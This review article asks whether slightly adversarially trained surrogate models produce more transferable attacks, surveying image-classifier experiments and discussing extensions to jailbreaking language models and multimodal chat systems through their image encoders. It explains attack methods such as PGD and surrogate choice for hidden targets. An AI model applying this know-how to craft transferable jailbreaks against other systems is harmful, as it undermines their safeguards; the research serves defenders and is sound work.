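# Are partly hardened AI models better sources of transferable attacks?

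## Transfer attacks, surrogates and partial hardening

A transfer attack is an input that an attacker prepares to fool one machine-learning model and then uses, unchanged, against another. The attacker has full access to the first model, called the surrogate, including its trained parameters. The second model, called the target, is the one the attacker ultimately wants to fool, and its internals are hidden. Because attacks transfer, keeping a model private does not protect it from attacks prepared on a public one.

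Hardening is any training meant to make a model resist attack or misuse. It makes the model a more difficult target, but it also changes how useful the model is as a surrogate. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found that transfer from image classifiers rose with a little hardening of the surrogate and fell again with more. It is much less clear whether language models behave the same way, because the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from comparing models that differ in many ways besides how hardened they are.

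### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change the label by adding a perturbation too small for a person to notice, and they named the resulting images adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective than these perturbations. In a test on handwritten digits, about half the images were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable to a person, while every adversarial image was misclassified with only about a sixteenth of that distortion.

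To find such a perturbation an attacker uses gradients. A gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters so that the loss goes down; the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image so that the loss goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this works so well because images have so many pixels: a tiny nudge to each one, always in the harmful direction, adds up to a large change in the output. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many small ones:

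$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, up or down. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the image within the attack budget, the largest perturbation the attacker may add to the original. Researchers usually state the budget as a share of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness range. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, gives 16/255 per pixel as common practice.

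Targeted attacks, which must make a classifier give a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker, are much harder to transfer than untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested both kinds on 100 photographs that five large classifiers all labelled correctly. Untargeted attacks prepared on one classifier cut the accuracy of the others to between 5% and 39%. Targeted attacks prepared on one classifier almost never made the others give the chosen label, although preparing them on several classifiers at once helped considerably.

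The corresponding attack on language models is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model answer a request it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak is probably closer to a targeted attack than an untargeted one, because a garbled or irrelevant reply doesn't help the attacker.

### Why attackers need a surrogate

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which a company offering a model over the internet does not release. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) got around this by sending inputs to a remotely hosted classifier and training a substitute on the labels it returned. They then used the substitute to create adversarial examples. A classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84% of them, and models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96% and 89%, respectively.

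That attacker still had to query the target while building the substitute. Later work often assumes less access. In *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), the attacker prepares the attack on any accessible model, without querying the target. This can succeed because separately trained networks share many of their mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that adversarial examples often fooled networks with a different design, and even networks trained on separate data. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, is therefore a ready-made surrogate.

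The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants. The definition is simple but researchers count in different ways:

- Springer and colleagues count every image, including those the target mislabelled before any attack, and plot that baseline alongside.
- Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, count only images that all the models under comparison got right beforehand.
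- Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, define a successful transfer as one that fools the surrogate as well as the target.
- Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, who study language models, report how much the share of harmful answers rises when they add the attack to the request.

Zhang and colleagues' definition of success matters most here, because it counts an image that fails on the surrogate as a failure even if it would have fooled the target. Strongly hardened surrogates resist attacks, so this definition alone could lower their measured success rates. Success rates are therefore hard to compare across papers, and the shape of a curve within one experiment is more trustworthy.

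### Two families of hardening

The main way to harden a classifier is adversarial training: attack the model during training, and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

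For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the formula's inner maximum finds the perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss on these worst cases as low as possible. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and trains the model on the perturbed images.

The training budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation the model is trained to withstand, and it measures how hardened a classifier is. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues trained a large network with a budget of 8/255 on a standard set of small photographs. It kept 46% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, while an ordinarily trained copy kept under 4%. The hardened network was less accurate on clean images, at 87% compared with 95%.

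The training budget and the attack budget are separate, so an attacker with a slightly hardened surrogate can use perturbations much larger than those the surrogate was trained on. The two budgets may also be measured differently. Springer and colleagues measure the training budget by the overall length of the perturbation across all pixels, and the attack budget by the largest change to any single pixel.

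Refusal training, the main way to harden a language model, works differently. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, rarely refuses anything. The 2026 paper *How I Aligned Your Model* compares checkpoints from successive training stages and finds that reliable refusal develops mostly during instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. This stage also makes the model refuse harmless requests more often.

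One method of refusal training is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs harmful requests with written refusals and trains the model to assign a higher probability to each successive word of the refusal. A small number of refusals can make a model at least appear safe. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which using refusals for about 5% of the training examples was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

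The other method is preference optimisation, which trains on judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate model to predict those judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In both cases the language model learns from bad answers as well as good ones, whereas in pure imitation it learns only from answers it should copy.

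The two methods are hard to compare fairly. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) set out to compare them on matched data, and it trained its imitation models on 20,000 prompts. But its preference method needed both a chosen and a rejected answer for every safety prompt, and that training set had only 11,179 prompts. The models therefore differed in training data as well as method.

Adversarial training exposes a classifier to the kind of attack it is meant to resist, whereas refusal training mostly exposes a language model to plainly worded harmful requests. Any resistance the language model gains to optimised inputs is a by-product. Refusal training also has no counterpart to $\varepsilon$, a single number that a researcher can increase gradually.

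### What "partial" can mean

Partial hardening is hardening that stops, or that the developer weakens, well short of the strongest level available for the model. That covers several quite different situations:

- a small training budget, with training otherwise run to completion
- few training steps, so that the model never finishes learning
- little safety data, such as a few hundred refusals among many ordinary examples
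- imitation without any preference optimisation afterwards

There is no good reason to expect a classifier hardened with a small training budget to behave like one whose training stopped early. The first is still accurate, but the second may not be, and the analysis by Zhang and colleagues implies that poor accuracy on ordinary images weakens a surrogate for reasons unrelated to hardening. They trained their models long enough to keep this from confounding their results.

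With language models, the last two situations often occur together. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on a dataset with a few hundred safety demonstrations and did no preference optimisation. Without an attack, the model gave harmful answers to about 2% of requests across five safety benchmarks, close to the 0% of a released model that had gone through RLHF. Under attack, the two models were no longer similar, and the imitation-trained model was highly vulnerable. Because it had both little safety data and no preference optimisation, the result does not show which of the two made it vulnerable.

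A model trained against too weak an attack can also appear hardened when tested on that attack, yet fail against a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues trained a network only on the single-step attack. It correctly labelled 95% of single-step adversarial images, compared with 90% of clean images, but 0% of images from PGD.

### The question

Suppose the target, the attack and the attack budget are fixed. The surrogate's hardening level $h$ runs from 0 (not hardened) to $h_{\max}$ (the strongest level available), and $T(h)$ is the attack success rate against the target. The question is whether $T(h)$ is non-monotonic, which here means that it first rises and then falls, so that attacks from some partly hardened surrogate ($0 < h < h_{\max}$) succeed more often than attacks from a surrogate at either extreme.

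Comparisons between surrogates need a fixed target because changing the target can reverse the result. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, PGD images prepared on an ordinary network left a second ordinary network of the same design with 7% accuracy, while images prepared on a hardened network left it with 72%. When the target was itself hardened, the hardened surrogate produced the stronger attack, leaving the target with 58% accuracy, compared with 78% for the ordinary surrogate. Studies like this one, which compare only ordinary and hardened surrogates, cannot show whether a partly hardened surrogate would produce more transferable attacks than either.

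The attack budget has to stay fixed too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that at 16/255 a perturbation may fool many models just by damaging the image, without exploiting any weakness the models share. They prefer 4/255, where success rates are far lower.

$T(h)$ is also distinct from how easy the surrogate itself is to attack. At 4/255, PGD run directly on an ordinary ResNet-50 network succeeded every time in their tests, and on a hardened version it succeeded 32% of the time. Attacks prepared on the hardened version fooled the ordinary one in only 6% of cases. Meade and colleagues found that a lightly hardened language model is easy to jailbreak, but that does not show that jailbreaks prepared on it will work on other models.

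The table below uses invented figures, chosen only to illustrate these distinctions.

| Hardening of the surrogate ($h$) | Success against the surrogate itself | Transfer to target A, $T(h)$ | Transfer to target B, $T(h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 30% | 3% |
| Partial | 85% | 60% | 15% |
| Full | 40% | 20% | 35% |

*Invented figures.*

The partly hardened surrogate is the best of the three against target A. Transfer to target B keeps rising with hardening, so an attacker would do best with the fully hardened surrogate. Neither pattern can be predicted from the second column, which falls steadily. Someone who tested only the top and bottom rows would miss the peak for A and conclude that hardening makes a surrogate worse against it. Even three levels are coarse, since transfer to B could peak between partial and full hardening.

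Classifier researchers can fill in such a table by training the same network at a series of budgets. With language models, even ordering the rows is hard. A model trained to imitate many refusals and a model trained to imitate a few and then trained with DPO are both partly hardened, but the definitions don't determine which has the higher $h$. Researchers can look for a measure inside the model, such as the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They would still need evidence that the measure tracks resistance to attack.

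## Experiments that vary how hardened an image classifier is

Springer et al. and Zhang et al. both measured how well attacks transfer from image classifiers hardened at a series of training budgets. Both found that transfer rises and then falls as the surrogate's budget grows. The position and height of the peak vary greatly with the target, the attack budget and the loss function the attacker uses.

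### Ten versions of one network

Springer and colleagues used ResNet50, a common convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters). Another research group had already trained and released versions of it with many different training budgets, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The experiment used ten of these versions, an ordinary one with a budget of 0 and nine hardened ones with budgets from 0.01 to 5.

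These budgets limit a perturbation's overall length. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes each colour value by about a fifteenth of one brightness step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A perturbation of length 3 changes each value by about two steps. The attacker in this experiment had a budget of 16/255, which allowed it to change every value by up to 16 steps. A surrogate with a training budget of 0.1 is hardened only very slightly by comparison.

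The researchers took 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, one from each class, and randomly assigned each image a wrong class as its target, using each class once. They used the same iterative method to prepare a targeted attack for every image on each version of ResNet50, then counted how often other networks predicted the assigned class. Their preferred attack raises that class's logit, the raw score a network computes before converting scores into probabilities. For comparison, they also ran the attack with cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers.

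The table shows percentage success rates for five of the ten targets in the paper's main comparison. The bottom row is a plain average over all ten, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Target | Logit loss, training budget 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Cross-entropy, training budget 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 | 10.4 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
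| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 40.5 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 19.9 |
| Average of ten targets | 35.0 | 62.5 | 52.2 | 10.3 | 43.9 | 53.9 |

With the logit loss, the convolutional targets follow the pattern in the paper's title. As the surrogate is hardened further, success against Xception rises from 45.9% to 77.2%, then falls to 56.1%. Across the full series of budgets, success against convolutional targets peaks at a budget of about 0.1 and keeps falling beyond 1. Against DenseNet121, the surrogate with a budget of 1 did worse than the ordinary one, so too much hardening can be worse for the attacker than none.

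ViT and CLIP behave differently. Both are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. CLIP learned to match pictures with short descriptions and was never trained specifically on ImageNet's labels. Targeted attacks from an ordinary ResNet50 almost always failed against both models. The success rate against CLIP was 0.4%, including any images that CLIP would have put in the chosen class anyway. That rate rose to 11.2% with a slightly hardened surrogate and to 26.7% at a budget of 1, although success against Xception had by then dropped by about 20 percentage points. Springer and colleagues put the best budget for transformer targets close to the range 0.5 to 1.

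The researchers point out that an attacker who doesn't know what kind of network the target is would therefore have to compromise on how much to harden the surrogate. The compromise still beats an ordinary surrogate comfortably, because any hardening up to some critical level helped against every ordinary target they tried.

The right half of the table shows that the best budget depends partly on the attack. With cross-entropy, the surrogate with a budget of 1 beat the one with a budget of 0.1 against eight of the ten targets, including Xception and VGG16. With the logit loss, it did so against only two, ViT and CLIP. The surrogates and images were the same in both cases. The finding that a budget of 0.1 is best therefore applies to convolutional targets attacked with the logit loss. Both budgets still count as partial hardening in this experiment, because the most hardened version available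 had a budget of 5.

The left side of the curve is much less sensitive to these choices. Raising the budget from 0 to 0.1 increased success against every target, both with these two losses and with a third. The smallest gain against a convolutional target was about six percentage points, with the logit loss against DenseNet121, where the ordinary surrogate was already doing well. Cross-entropy and the third loss gained only two to three points against CLIP, from a starting rate close to zero.

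Springer and colleagues repeated many of the tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and again found that slight hardening helped, though the improvement was smaller. Slight hardening also helped when they counted any wrong label as a success. They reused the images made for the targeted attack in that test, so the result doesn't show how well an attack designed to be untargeted would have worked.

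Later work on targeted attacks routinely uses slightly hardened surrogates. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes them as an accepted way to make targeted attacks transfer, and reports much stronger transfer from a ResNet18 and a ResNet50 trained at a budget of 0.01 than from ordinary surrogates. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports the same for a ResNet50 at that budget "in most cases". Each paper compares only one hardened level with an ordinary surrogate, so neither can show which level transfers best. They do suggest that transfer starts to improve at extremely small budgets.

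### Hardened targets

The targets so far were all ordinary networks, but Springer and colleagues also attacked networks adversarially trained at a budget of 3. Attacks prepared on the ordinary ResNet50 did not transfer to these networks, even though the perturbations were larger than any the networks had trained to withstand. Attacks succeeded substantially more often as the surrogate's training budget increased. This agrees with the two-level comparison by Mądry and colleagues, in which the hardened surrogate worked better against a hardened target.

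Zhang and colleagues found that even slight hardening of the target affects how well attacks transfer. They attacked VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. Against the network trained at 0.05, untargeted attacks from an ordinary ResNet18 succeeded 22% of the time and targeted attacks 5%. When the surrogate was trained at the same budget as the target, untargeted attacks succeeded 70% of the time and targeted attacks 36%.

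Matching the target's training method is evidently not enough to explain why the surrogate did better. The same experiment included targets trained with four kinds of data augmentation, which means altering the training images or labels to improve accuracy. For three of the four, attacks transferred considerably worse from a surrogate trained with the same augmentation as the target than from an ordinary surrogate. Results were mixed for the fourth, which blanks out parts of images. Something about adversarial training in particular therefore seems to matter.

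The best surrogate for attacking a hardened target is more hardened than the best one for attacking an ordinary target. With the same surrogates and the same attack, partial hardening can therefore be the most dangerous level against ordinary targets but not against hardened ones. Hardening a deployed classifier protects it from attacks prepared on ordinary public models, but less from attacks prepared on hardened ones.

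### The attack budget

Zhang and colleagues traced the rise and fall to a trade-off between how smoothly a surrogate's loss varies and how closely its gradients match the target's. To reproduce the pattern first, they trained ResNet18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 at seven non-zero budgets from 0.01 to 1, and ResNet50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at seven budgets from 0.05 to 5. They trained each version three times from different random starting points, which gives some idea of how much of any difference between versions is due to chance.

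Success rose and then fell on both datasets as the training budget increased. The best training budget depended on both the dataset and the attack budget. Comparing budgets directly across datasets is misleading because the images differ in size. A perturbation of a given length, spread evenly, changes each value seven times as much in a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image as in a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNette image.

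Their main tables compare one hardened surrogate per dataset with an ordinary one, at three attack budgets. The hardened surrogates were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones on clean images (94.3% vs. 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% vs. 96.7% on ImageNette). The hardening was therefore probably light, and poor accuracy does not explain the difference between the two kinds of surrogate. The figures below are percentage success rates for untargeted PGD attacks, with the ordinary surrogate first and the hardened one second.

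| Dataset and target | Attack budget 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 70.7, 65.3 | 93.0, 92.2 | 98.6, 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 42.3, 50.3 | 71.4, 82.7 | 90.6, 95.8 |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 17.5, 20.5 | 42.7, 68.7 | 81.4, 98.8 |
| ImageNette, VGG16 | 11.2, 14.7 | 28.7, 52.1 | 61.7, 96.5 |
| ImageNette, MobileNetV2 | 7.6, 15.3 | 18.3, 59.3 | 49.3, 97.5 |

On ImageNette, the hardened surrogate's advantage is small at an attack budget of 4/255 and very large at 16/255. Against VGG16, it grows from 3.5 percentage points to nearly 35. On CIFAR-10, the advantage has little room to grow this way because the ordinary surrogate already succeeds more than 90% of the time at the largest budget.

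At the smallest attack budget, 4/255, light hardening doesn't reliably help on CIFAR-10, but the evidence that it hurts is weak. With PGD, the hardened surrogate did about five points worse than the ordinary one against DenseNet121, a gap slightly larger than the variation between training runs. The two were level against a fourth CIFAR-10 target, InceptionV3. When Zhang and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, the hardened surrogate reached 61.0% against DenseNet121 and the ordinary one 58.6%, which is not a clear difference given the variation between runs.

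This matters because researchers disagree about which attack budget to study. Wang and colleagues prefer 4/255. At the customary 16/255, plain PGD on a hardened Swin-B, a transformer classifier, achieved an average success rate of 78.5% across four targets, without any of the refinements developed to improve transfer. They take this as a sign that the larger budget overestimates genuine transfer. If they are right, part of the advantage of hardened surrogates at 16/255 could come from perturbations that ruin the picture.

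The targeted results partly answer that objection, because ruining a picture should produce wrong labels but not one particular wrong label. On ImageNette at 16/255, hardening raised targeted success against VGG16 from 33.6% to 84.7%, and against MobileNetV2 from 19.5% to 88.3%. Springer and colleagues' results are also targeted, with 1,000 possible classes. Damage alone seems unlikely to account for such gains. The objection is stronger as a point about practical relevance, because at 4/255, targeted success on ImageNette was about 4% or lower with either surrogate, and hardening made almost no difference.

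Zhang and colleagues also tested surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameter settings where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. The method is designed to improve accuracy on new images, not to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, attacks made with such a surrogate fooled DenseNet121 88.5% of the time, far above both figures in the table. On ImageNette at 16/255, the hardened surrogate did better. Against MobileNetV2, for example, its attacks succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for sharpness-aware minimisation. Combining sharpness-aware minimisation with a penalty that keeps the network's outputs from changing quickly with the input gave better results than light adversarial training in almost every test.

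So partial hardening produces better surrogates than ordinary training, but it isn't the best way to build one. An attacker with the resources to train a surrogate would probably use another method. Partial hardening matters more for attackers who rely on models that other people have trained and released.

Compared with ordinary training, the data augmentations almost always reduced transfer, some of them severely. Even at the mildest setting, mixing patches of different images during training cut the attack success rate against DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 from 70.7% to 39.8%.

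### Commercial services

Laboratory targets are usually trained on the same data as the surrogate, which makes transfer easier. Zhang and colleagues therefore sent some of their ImageNette attacks to image-recognition services run by Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They made these attacks with an ordinary surrogate and two hardened ones, with training budgets of 1 and 5.

| Service | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
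|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 13.4% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Baidu | 53.8% | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| Alibaba | 52.2% | 82.6% | 60.0% |

*Untargeted attacks at an attack budget of 16/255.*

The surrogate with a budget of 1 was the best of the three in all twelve comparisons, which covered every service, at both 16/255 and 8/255, for targeted and untargeted attacks. Its lead over the ordinary surrogate was negligible for untargeted attacks on Amazon at 8/255. The most hardened surrogate usually did as well as the ordinary one or somewhat better at 16/255, but it was always worse at 8/255.

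These are the most realistic targets in either study, since the researchers knew nothing about the models behind the services. The absolute success rates are less reliable. On Amazon, the targeted rates were higher than the untargeted ones, so the two counts must use different rules, because under the usual definitions any image that gets the chosen wrong label is also an untargeted success. This doesn't affect comparisons between surrogates within one column.

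Zhang and colleagues say their figures contradict an earlier study of commercial services by Mao and colleagues, which found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer. Both results could be right if small and large training budgets have opposite effects, because a study that doesn't separate them could find little effect overall.

### Hardening cut short and training cut short

Stopping training early changes how transferable attacks are, even without hardening. This makes partial hardening hard to interpret when it comes from stopping early rather than from a small training budget.

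Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, showed this with ordinary classifiers. They trained five network designs on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), saved each network after every epoch, and used these checkpoints as surrogates. They then compared the best intermediate checkpoint with the one that had the lowest loss on held-out images. The lowest-loss checkpoint, which a developer would normally keep, came from between epochs 80 and 89.

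The intermediate checkpoints were much better surrogates than the fully trained networks. With a momentum-based version of the iterative attack and a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), a separately trained GoogLeNet had 27% accuracy on images made with the fully trained ResNet18 and under 6% on images made with the intermediate checkpoint. On ImageNet the gains were smaller and less consistent. An intermediate DenseNet121 checkpoint cut a ResNet18 target's accuracy to 5%, compared with 17% when the surrogate was fully trained, but with MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, the intermediate and fully trained versions hardly differed.

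Choosing the best of many checkpoints after seeing the results makes the method look somewhat better than it is. However, for nearly all of the attacks, the same checkpoint was best across targets, so an attacker could find it by testing attacks on other models.

The amount of training probably doesn't fully explain what makes these checkpoints useful, so "undertrained" may be a slightly misleading name for them. Miller and Vosoughi reduced the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, at epochs 30 and 60. For every starting value they tried, the best checkpoint came from epochs 30 to 35 or 60 to 65, just after one of the reductions. When they cycled the learning rate up and down, transfer rose and fell with it. The effect was also weaker with Adam, a training algorithm that sets a separate step size for each parameter.

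They then repeated the experiment with adversarial training, and the advantage of intermediate checkpoints disappeared. They trained two ResNet18 networks against changes of up to 0.05 per colour value, which is heavy hardening compared with the lightest levels in the other experiments. The networks' accuracy fell to about 80% on clean images and was about 41% under a 20-step attack. Intermediate checkpoints still helped when the adversarial training used a weaker method that left the network vulnerable to iterative attacks.

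Miller and Vosoughi's experiment doesn't quite show that cutting adversarial training short fails to produce a better surrogate, because the target was hardened too. Springer and colleagues found that more hardening of the surrogate is better against hardened targets, so an early, less hardened checkpoint would probably do worse regardless of other effects. Testing early checkpoints of adversarial training against ordinary targets would be more informative, but Miller and Vosoughi did not do this. They did show that the benefit of stopping ordinary training early does not automatically carry over to hardened networks.

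More recent work combines checkpoints instead of picking one. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (CVPR computer-vision conference, 2025), Li, He and colleagues used checkpoints from a single training run as a group of surrogates. They judged each checkpoint by the gap between its accuracy on training images and on held-out images. A large gap is a sign of overfitting, meaning the network has learned peculiarities of its training data that other networks are unlikely to share.

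Using checkpoints with small gaps made the attack more transferable, and adding the most overfitted ones made it less so. On ImageNet at 16/255, attacks built on the chosen checkpoints of one ResNet18 fooled four convolutional targets 89% of the time on average, compared with 52% for attacks built on a conventional group of four finished networks with different designs. Against transformer targets, the ResNet18 checkpoints did slightly worse, at 33% compared with 38%. Unlike in the earlier study, the choice of training algorithm made little difference. Average success on CIFAR-10 was 98% with Adam and nearly 100% with the standard method.

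Li and colleagues used no adversarially trained surrogates. They used the checkpoints as a group, so the main results do not give a success rate for each stage of training. The results still support the finding that a finished network can be a worse surrogate than an unfinished one. A rise and then a fall in surrogate quality is therefore not unique to hardening. Anyone who finds that a lightly trained safety model makes a good surrogate would need to check whether its light hardening or its short training was responsible.

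### Image encoders and chat models

Chat models that accept pictures usually contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. Public encoders such as CLIP's are natural surrogates for attacking these systems, and an attacker could first harden one to any chosen level. Using hardened encoders as surrogates would be the most direct way to extend the classifier experiments to language models.

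As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary an encoder's hardening step by step and measure transfer to multimodal chat models. Wang and colleagues' 2026 study includes an ordinary CLIP encoder and hardened encoders of the same design, but it compares hardened models with ordinary ones rather than testing a series of training budgets.

The CLIP results from Springer and colleagues come closest to the missing experiment but differ from it in two ways. CLIP was the target, and the surrogate was a convolutional classifier. CLIP was also used as a classifier, choosing the class label that best matched the picture. Making an encoder prefer one label out of a thousand is a much narrower goal than making a chat model write a harmful answer, so success at the first may be weak evidence of success at the second.

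### Limits of the designs

The strength of these experiments is that little besides the training budget differs between surrogates. When success against Xception rises from 46% to 77%, the network's design and the attack are the same, so the adversarial training must be responsible. Comparisons of models from different developers cannot isolate its effect in this way. They can also miss a peak. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no correlation between robustness and transfer in a set of defended CIFAR-10 models, but transfer that rises and then falls as robustness increases can also produce a correlation near zero.

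Adversarial training is responsible, but these experiments don't establish how it works. They vary only the budget, and a larger budget changes a network's accuracy, its gradients and the features it relies on all at once.

The rise is better established than the fall. It appears in both studies, for targeted and untargeted attacks, and on commercial services. The fall is real for many ordinary targets, but its size is uncertain because Springer and colleagues ran the same attack on every version of the network. Their comparison of loss functions shows that an attack well suited to a slightly hardened surrogate can be a poor choice for a more hardened one, so some of the fall may come from the attack rather than the surrogate. An attacker who tuned the method for each level of hardening might find a flatter curve that peaks at a higher level.

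The way successes are counted is a smaller worry. Zhang and colleagues count only attacks that also fool the surrogate, which could overstate the fall, but Springer and colleagues find a fall without that condition. Across all the surrogates in the later study, the share of images that fooled the surrogate was almost uncorrelated with transfer. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the training methods in that study were not adversarial training.

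The experiments used a narrow range of surrogates. Every graded series used a ResNet, and Springer and colleagues had only one network per budget because training more would have taken too much computation. It is unknown whether a transformer surrogate would show the same curve. This matters for any comparison with language models, nearly all of which are transformers.

A larger difference is the hardening itself, because refusal training seldom includes the optimised text that an attacker would later use. The classifier results are a good reason to look for a similar peak in language models, but they don't show how many refusals, or how much preference optimisation, would correspond to a budget of 0.1.

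## Theories of why a slightly hardened surrogate works better

There are two main explanations for why transfer improves with slight hardening and then declines with more. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the surrogate's loss. In their account, hardening makes the surrogate's gradients steadier, which helps the attacker, but also less similar to the target's gradients, which makes transfer harder. Springer and colleagues argue that a slightly hardened network relies on image patterns, or features, that other networks also use. More measurements support the first explanation, but most of them are correlations, and the experiments so far don't rule out either one.

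### Smoothness and gradient similarity

For a fixed network, the loss has a slope and a curvature at every image. The gradient gives the slope. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the gradient changes fastest. Zhang and colleagues measure a model's smoothness by averaging this eigenvalue over the data:

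$$\sigma_F=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 L_F(x,y)\big)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the surrogate and $L_F$ its loss. A smaller $\sigma_F$ means a smoother model.

Smoothness matters because attacks such as PGD follow the gradient for many small steps. The initial direction stays effective if the loss is smooth, but if the loss is sharply curved, the gradient soon changes direction and the final perturbation reflects curvature specific to the surrogate.

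Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and that of the target, $G$, at the same image:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\|\;\|\nabla_x L_G(x,y)\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means both gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Even a good surrogate has a low cosine. It averaged 0.14 between an ordinary ResNet18 and an ordinary VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. That is still far above chance, because two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

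### A lower bound on transfer

Zhang and colleagues connect these two quantities to transfer through a theorem, which they adapted from earlier work by Yang and colleagues. Their bound applies to untargeted attacks with an attack budget of $r$, measured as the overall length of the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)-(\gamma_F+\gamma_G)-\frac{r(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{r-c_G}-\frac{r(1-\alpha)}{r-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$$

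The terms are:

- $1-\alpha$ is the probability that the attack fools the surrogate.
- $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the two models' error rates on clean images. They count against transfer because a success requires both models to have been right beforehand.
- $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image in the data.
- $c_F$ and $c_G$ are distances along the surrogate's and the target's gradients, and the surrogate's smoothness enters through $c_F$.

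The definition of $c_F$ is

$$c_F=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}L_F(x+\delta,y')-L_F(x,y)-\tfrac12\bar\sigma_F r^2}{\|\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\|}$$

where $\bar\sigma_F$ is the highest curvature on any image. The first two terms of the numerator give how far the loss on the correct label must rise before a wrong label wins. The third subtracts the most that curvature could have contributed to the rise. Dividing by the slope turns the remainder into a distance. An attack that fools the surrogate must therefore have moved the image at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient.

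For the target, $c_G$ is the corresponding distance that is enough to change its label on every image, so its definition takes a maximum and adds the curvature term rather than subtracting it. A step along the surrogate's gradient also moves along the target's gradient to the extent that the two agree, and the square root measures the loss from disagreement. With everything else fixed, the bound is higher when the surrogate is smoother, because $c_F$ is larger, and when the surrogate's gradients are closer to the target's.

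However, hardening also changes the length of the surrogate's gradient and the losses in the numerator of $c_F$, and it raises $\alpha$ by making the surrogate harder to fool. The theorem doesn't determine the combined effect of these changes.

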